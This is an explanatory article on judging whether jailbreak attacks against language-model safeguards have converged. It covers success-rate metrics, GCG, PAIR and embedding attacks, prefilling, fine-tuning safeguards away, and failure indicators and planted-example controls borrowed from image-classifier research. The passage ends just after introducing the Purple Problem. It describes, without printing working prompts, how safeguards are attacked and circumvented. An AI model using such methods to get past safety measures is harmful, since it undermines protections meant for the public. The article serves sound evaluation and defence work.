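# Checking whether jailbreak attacks have converged in tests of language-model safeguards

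## What a failed jailbreak attack does and does not show

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak attack is a procedure that tries to get the help anyway. Researchers run these attacks to measure how well safeguards work. A safeguard is any training method, filter or other measure meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. In June 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues reported in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that one kind of attack succeeded on 9.6% of harmful requests against a Llama-3 model with their new safeguard. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler made a few changes to the same attack and succeeded on 100%.

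The model had not changed in between. The 9.6% depended on both the attack and the model, and no one could tell from that figure alone how much each contributed.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a test set of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues took theirs from HarmBench, a public framework that supplies both requests and standard attacks. The choice of requests matters because developers have put much of their effort into a narrow range of misuse, so a success rate measured on one category is poor evidence about another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker described a model that the group jailbroke in about 5 hours on biological misuse and in about 10 minutes on other harmful categories.

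The attack turns each request into an input for the model. Some attacks use handwritten templates, while others search for an input that works. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to the end of the request and uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's replies.

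A jailbreak attack targets a model together with its safeguards. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples or human preferences so that it declines harmful requests. Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes while processing text. Training pushes the vectors that accompany harmful output away from their original direction, so that a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal or incoherent text. Unlearning aims to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, so that the model can reveal little even when refusal fails. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes the representations of hazardous text toward a fixed random direction.

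Commercial products usually add classifiers, separate models that watch a conversation and can block it. A test result applies only to the configuration tested. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, are for the model without its full production safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure that layer alone.

The model then responds, usually by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can yield a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many responses to sample. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides whether each response counts as harmful compliance. Some attacks also use a judge during their search, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends using a different one for the final count where possible.

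The result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the judge scores the attack as successful. *JailBound* (2026) gives it as a formula. For N attack prompts q₁ to q_N, one per request in the simplest case,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(J(q_i, M(q_i)) \ge \eta\big)$$

Here M(qᵢ) is the target model's response, J is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and η is the threshold for success, which *JailBound* sets at 0.5. The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

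Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the judge, J. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that some papers counted success by an exact match on the response's first words while others relied on manual reading, which made their success rates hard to compare. Automatic judges have since become more sophisticated, but according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the widely used ones still define success differently, so one may count a response as a success when another does not.

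### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

The developer of a safeguard would like to know the worst case: how much harm the best possible attack could get out of the model. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness as a maximization over permitted inputs. With harm as the quantity to maximize, their definition becomes

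$$H^*(x) = \max_{x' \in C(x)} h(x, f(x'))$$

where x is a harmful request, C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may submit in pursuit of it, f(x′) is the model's response, and h measures how much that response helps with x. Since responses vary from run to run, it is easiest to read h as a probability: the chance that the attacker gets real help within some fixed number of responses.

No practical attack computes this maximum. An attack returns one member of C(x), call it x_A, and by the definition of a maximum

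$$h(x, f(x_A)) \le H^*(x)$$

This holds for every attack, even after averaging over a test set. The true success rate of any attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, which gives an upper bound on the model's robustness. The 9.6% from 2024 was correct as an estimate of such a lower bound. It meant that an attacker could get the model to comply with at least about 9.6% of the requests, and it would be a mistake to read it as "at most."

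However, the inequality concerns real harm, while an ASR counts the responses a judge labels harmful. A judge that flags harmless responses can push the measured rate above what any attacker could achieve, so a high ASR also needs checking.

Showing that a model is robust would take a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted input does more than a stated amount of damage. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the most damaging input exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, which makes it in effect infeasible for large models. Even for image classifiers, most certification methods did not scale to large datasets or added a lot of computation, and the size of language models and the complexity of natural language make certification harder still. So in practice, the evidence that a language model is robust consists mostly of failed attacks.

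A jailbreak attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack's search is weak. Searching over text means choosing among discrete tokens, and with Llama-3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take about 10¹⁰² forms. White-box attacks on image classifiers could generally break an undefended model completely. Automated attacks on language models, as Schwinn and colleagues described them in 2025, typically fell well short of 100% success even against undefended models, and human jailbreakers did better.

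Zou and colleagues found that harmful requests sent to the ordinary refusal-trained Llama-3 model succeeded 12.4% of the time with no attack, but only 3.7% of the time with AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes jailbreak prompts. Someone who saw only the AutoDAN result could conclude that the model was more robust than it was, because plain requests succeeded more often.

Sometimes the attack finds a working input, but the evaluator samples too few responses to notice. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared ten responses to each prompt. For most prompts the judge's scores did not vary at all, but for nearly one in five they ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. A single response to one of those prompts gives almost no information about the worst case.

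The judge may also miss successful attacks. The judge used for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 21 of the 85 Gemini 3.1 Pro responses that humans had labeled positive.

Finally, the attack may optimize a badly chosen objective. Gradient-based attacks rarely maximize harm directly, because a judgment of harm is hard to differentiate. They maximize a proxy instead, typically the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen compliant phrase. A model can produce that phrase without then saying anything useful to the attacker. Schwinn and Geisler found models that completed the target phrase and then kept printing the letter x.

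### Convergence is not the worst case

One remedy for a weak search is to run it longer and see whether the attack still improves. An attack has converged when more search of the same kind no longer improves it. Convergence largely rules out the possibility that the evaluator stopped too early, but it doesn't show how the safeguard would perform against the strongest possible attack. A search can settle at a poor local optimum, a point that is better than all of its neighbors but much worse than the best point overall.

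An attack can converge without finding the worst case. Suppose an attacker may add two words to a request, each either A or B. The model complies 10% of the time with AA, 5% with AB or BA, and 90% with BB. The search starts at AA. At each step it tries every single-word replacement and keeps the best one if it raises the compliance rate. Both replacements available from AA lower the rate to 5%, so the search stays there however many more steps it runs. It has converged at 10%, although the worst case is 90%. If it had started at AB, it would have reached BB in one step.

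GCG has far more positions and candidate tokens to choose from, but it also replaces one token at a time, so in principle it can get stuck for the same reason. A flat curve is evidence about how the search procedure performed from that starting point and with those settings.

If an evaluator runs only one configuration of an attack, the choice of configuration can determine which safeguard looks nearly unbreakable. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compares six configurations of an embedding attack, which optimizes the numerical vectors fed to the model without requiring them to match real tokens. Under one configuration, the ASR was 20% against RepBend, another training-based safeguard, and 2% against circuit breakers. Under another, it was 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers.

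### What the attacker can reach

The worst case also depends on the attacker's access, since access determines which inputs belong to C(x). *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) makes the usual distinction between black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and observe text or output probabilities, and white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and internal states. A finer distinction helps when reading evaluations.

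| Access | What it allows | Who realistically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading responses | Any user of a chatbot |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how likely the model rates possible next tokens, which gives a search finer feedback | Developers whose programming interface returns them; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Prefilling | Supplying the first words of the model's answer, so that it continues from them | Developers whose interface permits it; anyone running an open-weight model |
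| Gradients and embeddings | Computing how changes to the input affect the attack's objective; feeding in vectors that match no real token | Anyone running an open-weight model; the developer's own staff |
| Weights | Retraining or editing the model to remove a safeguard | Anyone who has downloaded, or stolen, the weights |

The last two rows usually go together, because computing gradients requires the weights, but they differ in what the evaluator lets the attacker do. A fine-tuning attack changes the model f by training its weights further, while an attack on inputs leaves f unchanged. A low ASR under every input attack is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because its users can retrain it.

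An attacker with access to gradients can still type ordinary text, so extra access cannot lower the highest success rate an attacker could achieve. Measured success rates are sometimes lower with more access, however. When Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on a Mistral model, PAIR, which needs only text, succeeded on 23.3% of requests, and the embedding attack on 15.7%. Any text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker free to choose the whole sequence should do at least as well as PAIR. The comparison is loose, because an embedding attack that alters only part of the input can try only some of those sequences. Still, when an attacker with more access does worse, it is reasonable to suspect that the search was weak.

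Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks unrealistically strong as a threat to proprietary models, whose users cannot submit raw vectors, and mostly relevant to open-weight models. They still recommend these attacks as a sanity check. White-box results also matter because attackers can develop a prompt on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Schwinn and colleagues report that suffixes optimized on open models worked against the largest proprietary models in 2023, and that some of those models resisted them after updates. Without access to the models' internals, researchers could not tell whether the updated models were more robust or their providers had only added a filter.

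### Evaluations and release decisions

Developers now rely on such tests when deciding whether to release a model. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards, which it then judged sufficient for release. The evidence included a set of cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations on which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

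By the lower-bound argument, the 91.5% is an upper limit on how often the model would refuse those requests under the best attack. The improvement over Sol is evidence of greater resistance to the attacks in that set, but how far it extends to other attacks depends on how thoroughly the attacks in the set were optimized. In support of its decision, OpenAI also cited system-level classifiers, monitoring and continued red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it had already used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

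Few evaluators expect a search for jailbreaks to find nothing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the expert effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The *AI Security Leaderboard* measures this kind of effort in dollars, starting from total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Like an attack success rate, a cost figure depends on the attacker's skill, so a better attacker may pay less.

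A tester's access can determine what a pre-release test finds. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one model that OpenAI supplied to SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks. On a benchmark about evading the screening of DNA orders, the variants with full production safeguards refused every request. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused 100%. SecureBio reported this before launch, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. This was a test of refusals, not a jailbreak search, but access matters in both. A tester with only an ordinary user's access would have recorded 100% refusal from the start, with no sign that a single layer of safeguards was producing it.

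## Convergence checks from image classifiers and how they transfer

Researchers who study image classifiers learned to distrust failed attacks well before language models had safeguards to test, and many checks on jailbreak evaluations come from their work. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker may add any perturbation δ to the picture x as long as the perturbation's size stays within a bound ε, for example a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

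The usual attack looks for the perturbation that minimizes a loss L, a number that falls as the classifier moves toward the mistake the attacker wants:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. Each step uses the gradient to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the picture a little that way, and pulls it back if it has left the permitted region. Evaluators then report robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier still gets right under attack. Low robust accuracy means the attack worked.

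### Where the checks came from

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients: adversarial examples still existed within the allowed perturbation bound, but following the gradient no longer led to them. Some defenses included a step with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed each time it was computed, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

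Athalye and colleagues found a workaround for each of these problems. When a step had no derivative, they ran the defended model as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). To handle randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For vanishing and exploding gradients, they rewrote the problem in different variables. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

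*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five behaviors that suggest obfuscated gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expands the list into a long checklist. Several of the checks rest on the principle that giving an attacker more options cannot make the best possible attack worse.

An attack with more access to the model should do at least as well as one with less. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two picture by picture, since an average can hide cases where only the weaker attack succeeded. Loosening the bound on how much the attacker may change a picture should likewise never lower the success rate. With no bound, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, or turn every picture solid gray. An unbounded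 attack that fails must therefore be faulty.

Extra iterations should not lower the success rate of an attack that keeps its best result, and they should stop raising it once the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises. They report that white-box attacks on the common image benchmarks generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one case took a million. They also recommend starting the search from at least ten random points, because a search can get stuck near a bad starting point.

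Carlini and colleagues called their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient," and the next round of broken defenses confirmed this. By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defenses from major conferences and broke all of them using only published techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack built for some other defense. Others had minimized a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed. Doubling the iterations does not reveal a poorly chosen loss, because the attack still converges, but on the wrong objective.

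A defense can also pass all five of the 2018 checks and still depend on obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with a method that injects random noise into the network. In one of their settings, the noise raised robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack from 65.4% to 70.3%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, robust accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the noise.

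*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that another promising image defense was not highly robust, and describes the problem with defense evaluations as mainly methodological. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no image defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Six indicators of attack failure

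A checklist helps only if evaluators follow it, and many did not. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) replaced part of the checklist with six measurements that a program can take, each designed to detect a particular fault in the attack.

Two of them come before the attack, on a small sample of pictures. The *unavailable gradients* indicator triggers if the gradient at the input is exactly zero or if computing it returns an error. The remedy is BPDA. The *unstable predictions* indicator measures how much the loss jumps around near the input. The program draws s random points from a tiny ball around x, records their losses L₁ to L_s, and compares them with the loss L₀ at x itself:

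$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within a radius of 0.001 and flagged any V of 10% or more. The exact threshold hardly mattered in their tests, since models with noisy gradients scored above 40% and the others close to 0. The remedy for noisy gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT).

*Silent success* means that the attack found an adversarial example during the search but returned a later point that fails. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, which all returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had worked. The fix is to return the best point found during the search.

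The *incomplete optimization* indicator is a test of convergence. Let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss that the attack has reached by step i, so that the curve can only fall or stay level. For an attack of n steps,

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

D is the fall in the lowest loss so far over the last k steps, as a share of its total fall. Pintor and colleagues set k to 10 and flagged the attack if D was 1% or more. For example, if the lowest loss falls from 4.00 to 1.00 over 100 steps and was 1.06 ten steps before the end, D is 0.06/3.00, or 2%, and the attack needs more steps or a different step size. If it had been 1.01 at that point, D would be about 0.3% and the attack would not be flagged.

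In an attack of only ten steps, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D equals 1 whenever the loss fell at all. Pintor and colleagues measured a D of 1 for a defense whose designers had stopped the attack after ten steps. An attack that makes no progress, however, looks converged. Defensive distillation, another defense they tested, makes the gradient vanish numerically. D was 0 there, although the attack had left robust accuracy at 95% and a corrected attack reduced it to 1%. A low D is therefore informative only if the two gradient indicators have found no problem, so the procedure checks those first.

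Some evaluators attack a simplified copy of the model, called a surrogate, because the real model has a component that blocks gradients. The *transfer failure* check triggers when the attack fools the surrogate but not the real model. The attack then needs to account for the missing component, which Pintor and colleagues had no automatic way to do.

The last indicator, *unconstrained attack failure*, is the unbounded check from the earlier guidelines. The program removes the bound ε and runs the attack again. If the attack still fails, the search is probably stuck in a flat region or a bad local minimum, and the evaluator should try a different loss.

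### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defenses on 100 images each. They chose most of the defenses because earlier work had shown the original evaluations to be wrong. The exception was Deep Neural Rejection, which nobody had broken before.

| Defense | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, corrected attack |
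|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest activations in each layer) | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity (several deliberately different networks) | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 48% | 0% |
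| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detects suspicious inputs) | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression of the input | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure on a surrogate | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (adds a class for suspected attacks) | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 75% | 3% |

Switching to a stronger automatic attack would have caught some of these errors. Pintor and colleagues also tried AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, with two losses. It brought ensemble diversity down to 0% with either loss. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength it reached 3% with one loss but only 68% with the other, and against JPEG compression it never got below 51%. The indicators were useful because they identified the specific problem to fix.

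As controls, Pintor and colleagues included an undefended network, with a robust accuracy of 0%, and an adversarially trained one, with 48%. Neither triggered any indicator. The second control is more informative because it shows that an attack can fail on nearly half the images without triggering an indicator. However, two controls are too few to give a good estimate of how often the indicators would flag a sound evaluation.

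That matters for another of their results. They ran AutoPGD on six more published models, with robust accuracies between 47% and 90%, and the unconstrained indicator triggered for all six. They concluded that these evaluations were unreliable, which is fair as a judgment of the attack, because it failed even where success was certainly possible. But they did not build a better attack for these models, so the results don't show how much lower the true robust accuracies are, or whether they are lower at all.

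Pintor and colleagues state explicitly that even if no indicator triggers, a different and more powerful attack may still succeed. They compare this with software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs without showing that a program has none.

### Counterparts for language models

One of the additional tests by Pintor and colleagues comes close to the situation with text. It used MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs from their raw bytes. Byte values are labels with no useful notion of distance between them, so the researchers could not sample from a small ball around the input. They sampled instead in the network's embedding space, where each byte corresponds to a vector, and mapped the results back to real bytes. The other five indicators needed no change. Three of the six triggered, including silent success on 12% of the samples.

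Tokens raise the same difficulty as bytes. Language models add others because their responses are random, deciding whether an attack succeeded requires judging what the response means, and there is no agreed limit on how far an attacker may change the input. In the table below, the target loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen compliant opening. GCG and similar attacks try to reduce this loss.

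| Indicator | Counterpart for a language model | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Check that token replacements suggested by the gradient lower the target loss more than random replacements do | A gradient can exist and still mislead, because replacing a token is a jump and not a small step |
| Unstable predictions | Sample several responses to the same prompt, and to slightly edited versions of it | Most nearby vectors match no real token, and responses vary even when the loss does not |
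| Silent success | Judge responses from every step of the search | Success depends on a judge, whose errors accumulate over many steps |
| Incomplete optimization | Compute D on the target loss, or on the best judge score so far | The target loss is only a proxy for harm, and a token search can stay level for many steps before it improves |
| Transfer failure | Take prompts that worked on an open model, or with the filters off, and run them on the full system | On a closed product, nobody outside can tell which component stopped the attack, and a single refusal may be chance |
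| Unconstrained attack failure | Run an embedding attack with no limit on the size of the vectors | Text attacks have no distance bound to remove, and no text input is certain to work |

Silent success and incomplete optimization, the two indicators that need only a log of the search, are the easiest to transfer to jailbreak attacks. A later section applies the formula for D to a GCG loss curve.

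The gradient indicators need more adaptation for language models. Optimizing directly over tokens is intractable, as *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so GCG uses the gradient only to pick out promising replacements. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random. If that is right, checking that the gradient is nonzero reveals almost nothing, and the evaluator has to test whether the gradient helps the search. Comparing the replacements it picks with random ones would test this with little compute.

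Unlike in image classifiers, the randomness in a language model comes from sampling the response. The target loss for a given prompt is fixed, apart from small numerical errors, so V could be close to 0 even when only some of the sampled responses comply. For randomized image defenses, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness and confirming that the attack then works. The obvious equivalent for language models is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token.

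Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different responses to the same prompt. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for jailbreak research, compares responses that a model generated in batches with responses it generated one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token response both ways in 19% of cases with the standard code and 71% with corrected code. An evaluator who reruns a failed attack may therefore get a different result for reasons unrelated to the attack or the safeguard.

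Jailbreak evaluations probably often miss successful prompts that an attack finds along the way, a failure known as silent success. Most evaluation frameworks, according to *AdversariaLLM*, test only the final prompt or the one with the best proxy score. *TACS* (2026) reports that the candidates with the lowest current loss are often not the ones that lead to the best jailbreaks. Testing every step avoids the problem but requires many more judgments. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success over 250 steps is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 71%. Image researchers never had this problem because they could check the predicted class directly. An evaluator who judges every step of a jailbreak attack needs to confirm the flagged responses in some other way.

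The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can cause transfer failures that are easy to miss. GCG edits tokens directly, but a chatbot user types text, and some token sequences cannot be produced by any text. For instance, if the end of the request and the start of the suffix form a common fragment, the tokenizer merges them, and the model receives different tokens from those the attack optimized. Older tools check the suffix alone and miss such merges. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, a filter that checks the whole conversation caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing tools, and these additional sequences affected 94% of the runs. Together with other tokenization fixes, the filter raised the ASR on some models by up to 28% with the same attack, weights and requests.

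### Does the unbounded-attack check survive?

Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluators cannot apply the unbounded check directly to language models. The check works for an image classifier because a successful input certainly exists once the bound is removed, and a working optimizer should be able to find it, so an attack that still fails must be broken.

Convergence checks for image classifiers rely on two assumptions that cannot be relied on for text: that an unbounded attack will succeed, and that the evaluator can name an input that must work. Jailbreak attacks are already unbounded in most evaluations, since a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input looked like, yet they still fail. Schwinn and colleagues note that even unconstrained attacks cannot currently break models without considerable manual effort. The evaluator also has no text input that must work in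 the way that a photograph of a dog must work against a cat classifier. The nearest equivalent might be to ask the model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplies, but the model could refuse, and Rando and colleagues call this a trivial attack that exposes no meaningful vulnerability.

The failure of an unbounded text attack therefore does not prove that the attack is broken. Nearly every automated attack fails this check, so it doesn't help find the ones with a fixable fault. The check on access has a similar weakness. Human jailbreakers often do better than white-box searches, so this check would mark almost every gradient-based jailbreak evaluation as suspect.

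The natural reply is to move the check into embedding space, where the attacker can adjust vectors continuously and gradients work much as they do for pixels. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that embedding attacks get past a model's training more efficiently than attacks on tokens. Schwinn and Geisler recommended them as a sanity check, and their improved attack succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers as well. (Leo Schwinn is the first author of all these papers, including the one from 2025, so the reply and the objection come largely from the same people.)

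There is even a mathematical argument that a successful input exists. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a GPT-style transformer can produce almost any output from some sequence of input vectors. The blocks of such a model have the form

$$g(x) = x + f(N(x))$$

where f is continuous and N is a normalization step whose output never exceeds a fixed size. To get a desired output y, one needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(N(x)). Because N(x) is bounded and f is continuous, f(N(x)) cannot be larger than some number M. The function that takes x to y − f(N(x)) therefore maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the x that produces y. Since each block can produce any output, so can a stack of blocks.

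The theorem only partly covers embedding attacks. It assumes that the attacker chooses every input vector and reads the whole output from a single pass through the model. But when a chatbot writes an answer, each token it generates goes back in as a fixed vector that the attacker does not control. For a generated answer, the theorem therefore guarantees only the first token. Jiang and Haghtalab say that it does not directly apply to prompt attacks on models that generate text this way, and that the existence of an input does not mean anyone can find it efficiently. The case for the embedding check therefore rests mostly on evidence that well-tuned embedding attacks have worked on the models where researchers tried them.

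That seems enough to make the check useful on open-weight models. If an unbounded embedding attack fails where similar attacks have succeeded, the evaluator should suspect the learning rate, the number of steps or the code before concluding that the safeguard worked.

A successful embedding attack is much weaker evidence about harm. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The sentence could not have been in the model's training data, so the information must have come from the input vectors. An embedding attack with few enough constraints on those vectors could likewise "extract" dangerous instructions that the model never learned. This is similar to swapping the cat image for the dog image, which was fine as a test of the optimizer because nobody took it for a real vulnerability.

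An evaluator also learns little about the token search from this check. Suppose an embedding attack succeeds on a model and GCG fails, with the same target phrase and the same judge. The target phrase and the judge are probably adequate, and GCG failed either because its search was too weak or because no suffix of that length works. To tell which, the evaluator needs a case where a working text input is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers, between passive checks that look for signs of trouble and an active test of the attack. For language models, the evaluator can plant a working input in advance and see whether the attack finds it.

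## Testing the attack where success is known to be possible

A positive control is a test case where the evaluator already knows that an attack can succeed. The evaluator runs the attack on this case before drawing conclusions from its failures elsewhere. If the attack doesn't find a working input here, its failure against a real safeguard is only weak evidence that the safeguard works, because the attack might well have failed anyway.

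### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built such a control for image classifiers. They changed each defended classifier so that an adversarial example had to exist, then attacked it the way the defense's designers had attacked the original. For each test picture, they went through four steps:

1. Draw random pictures from well inside the permitted distance ε of the test picture, and others from exactly that distance.
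2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, to get a feature vector for each.
3. Train a new last layer to put the test picture and the inner pictures in one class and the boundary pictures in another.
4. Keep the new classifier only if it sorts all of these pictures correctly. Otherwise, skip this test picture.

If f* is the original network without its last layer and g is the new layer, the modified classifier is

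$$h = g \circ f^*$$

Every boundary picture is now an adversarial example, since it lies within the permitted distance but falls in the other class. f* has not changed, so anything in it that hinders the attack, such as a vanishing gradient, is still there.

The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried about as many random pictures as the attack had used queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

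Eleven of the thirteen published evaluations examined failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, but nobody had broken the other two. For one of these, the original attack scored 0.04, and its code had left some of the network's internal statistics free to change during the attack. Fixing that and running 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and cut the defense's robust accuracy from about 60% to at most 1%. The other defense used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, and the original attack had ignored the detector. An attack that took it into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

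Two faulty evaluations passed the control. In one, the designers set a sound attack to move pictures away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's existing mistakes. The control could not expose this error because the modified classifier makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

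### Brute-force controls for text

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to language models. They had tried two attacks older than GCG, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time, and they wanted to know whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak.

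They built their controls on GPT-2 by brute force. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what the model produced next. After "Barack," for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama," but a few unusual sequences lead to something else. The attack then had to make the model produce the rarest continuation the search had found, so a solution was known to exist, and checking whether the attack had succeeded required no judge.

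ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases known to be solvable, and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

A pass rate gives a rough idea of how much a failed attack is worth. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a jailbreak exists or does not, and assumes that real jailbreaks are as hard to find as the planted ones. If the attack passes a share p of the controls and then fails on the real model, the probability that a jailbreak exists is

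$$P(\text{jailbreak exists} \mid \text{attack failed}) = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

With ARCA's pass rate of 11.1%, the probability falls from 50% to 47%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. With a pass rate of 95%, it would fall to about 5%.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed where these had failed. GCG, published later in 2023, did.

### The unprotected model as a baseline

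It takes less work to run the same attack, with the same settings, on the model without its safeguard. The Vicuna experiments included such a comparison between LLaMA, a chat model with no safety training, and Vicuna, a version of it with safety training. When ARCA could change tokens after the user's question, it succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, which is some evidence that the training made the attack harder. When the tokens had to come before the question, it succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. We can't judge a safeguard using an attack that rarely works even without it, so the 6% is not evidence for or against the training.

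Success on the unprotected model shows that the code works and that the settings are adequate for an easy target, but a harder target may need very different settings.

### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained models never to output the word "purple" and then attacked them. The safeguard fails if a response contains "purple" or "Purple," so it is always clear whether an attack succeeded.

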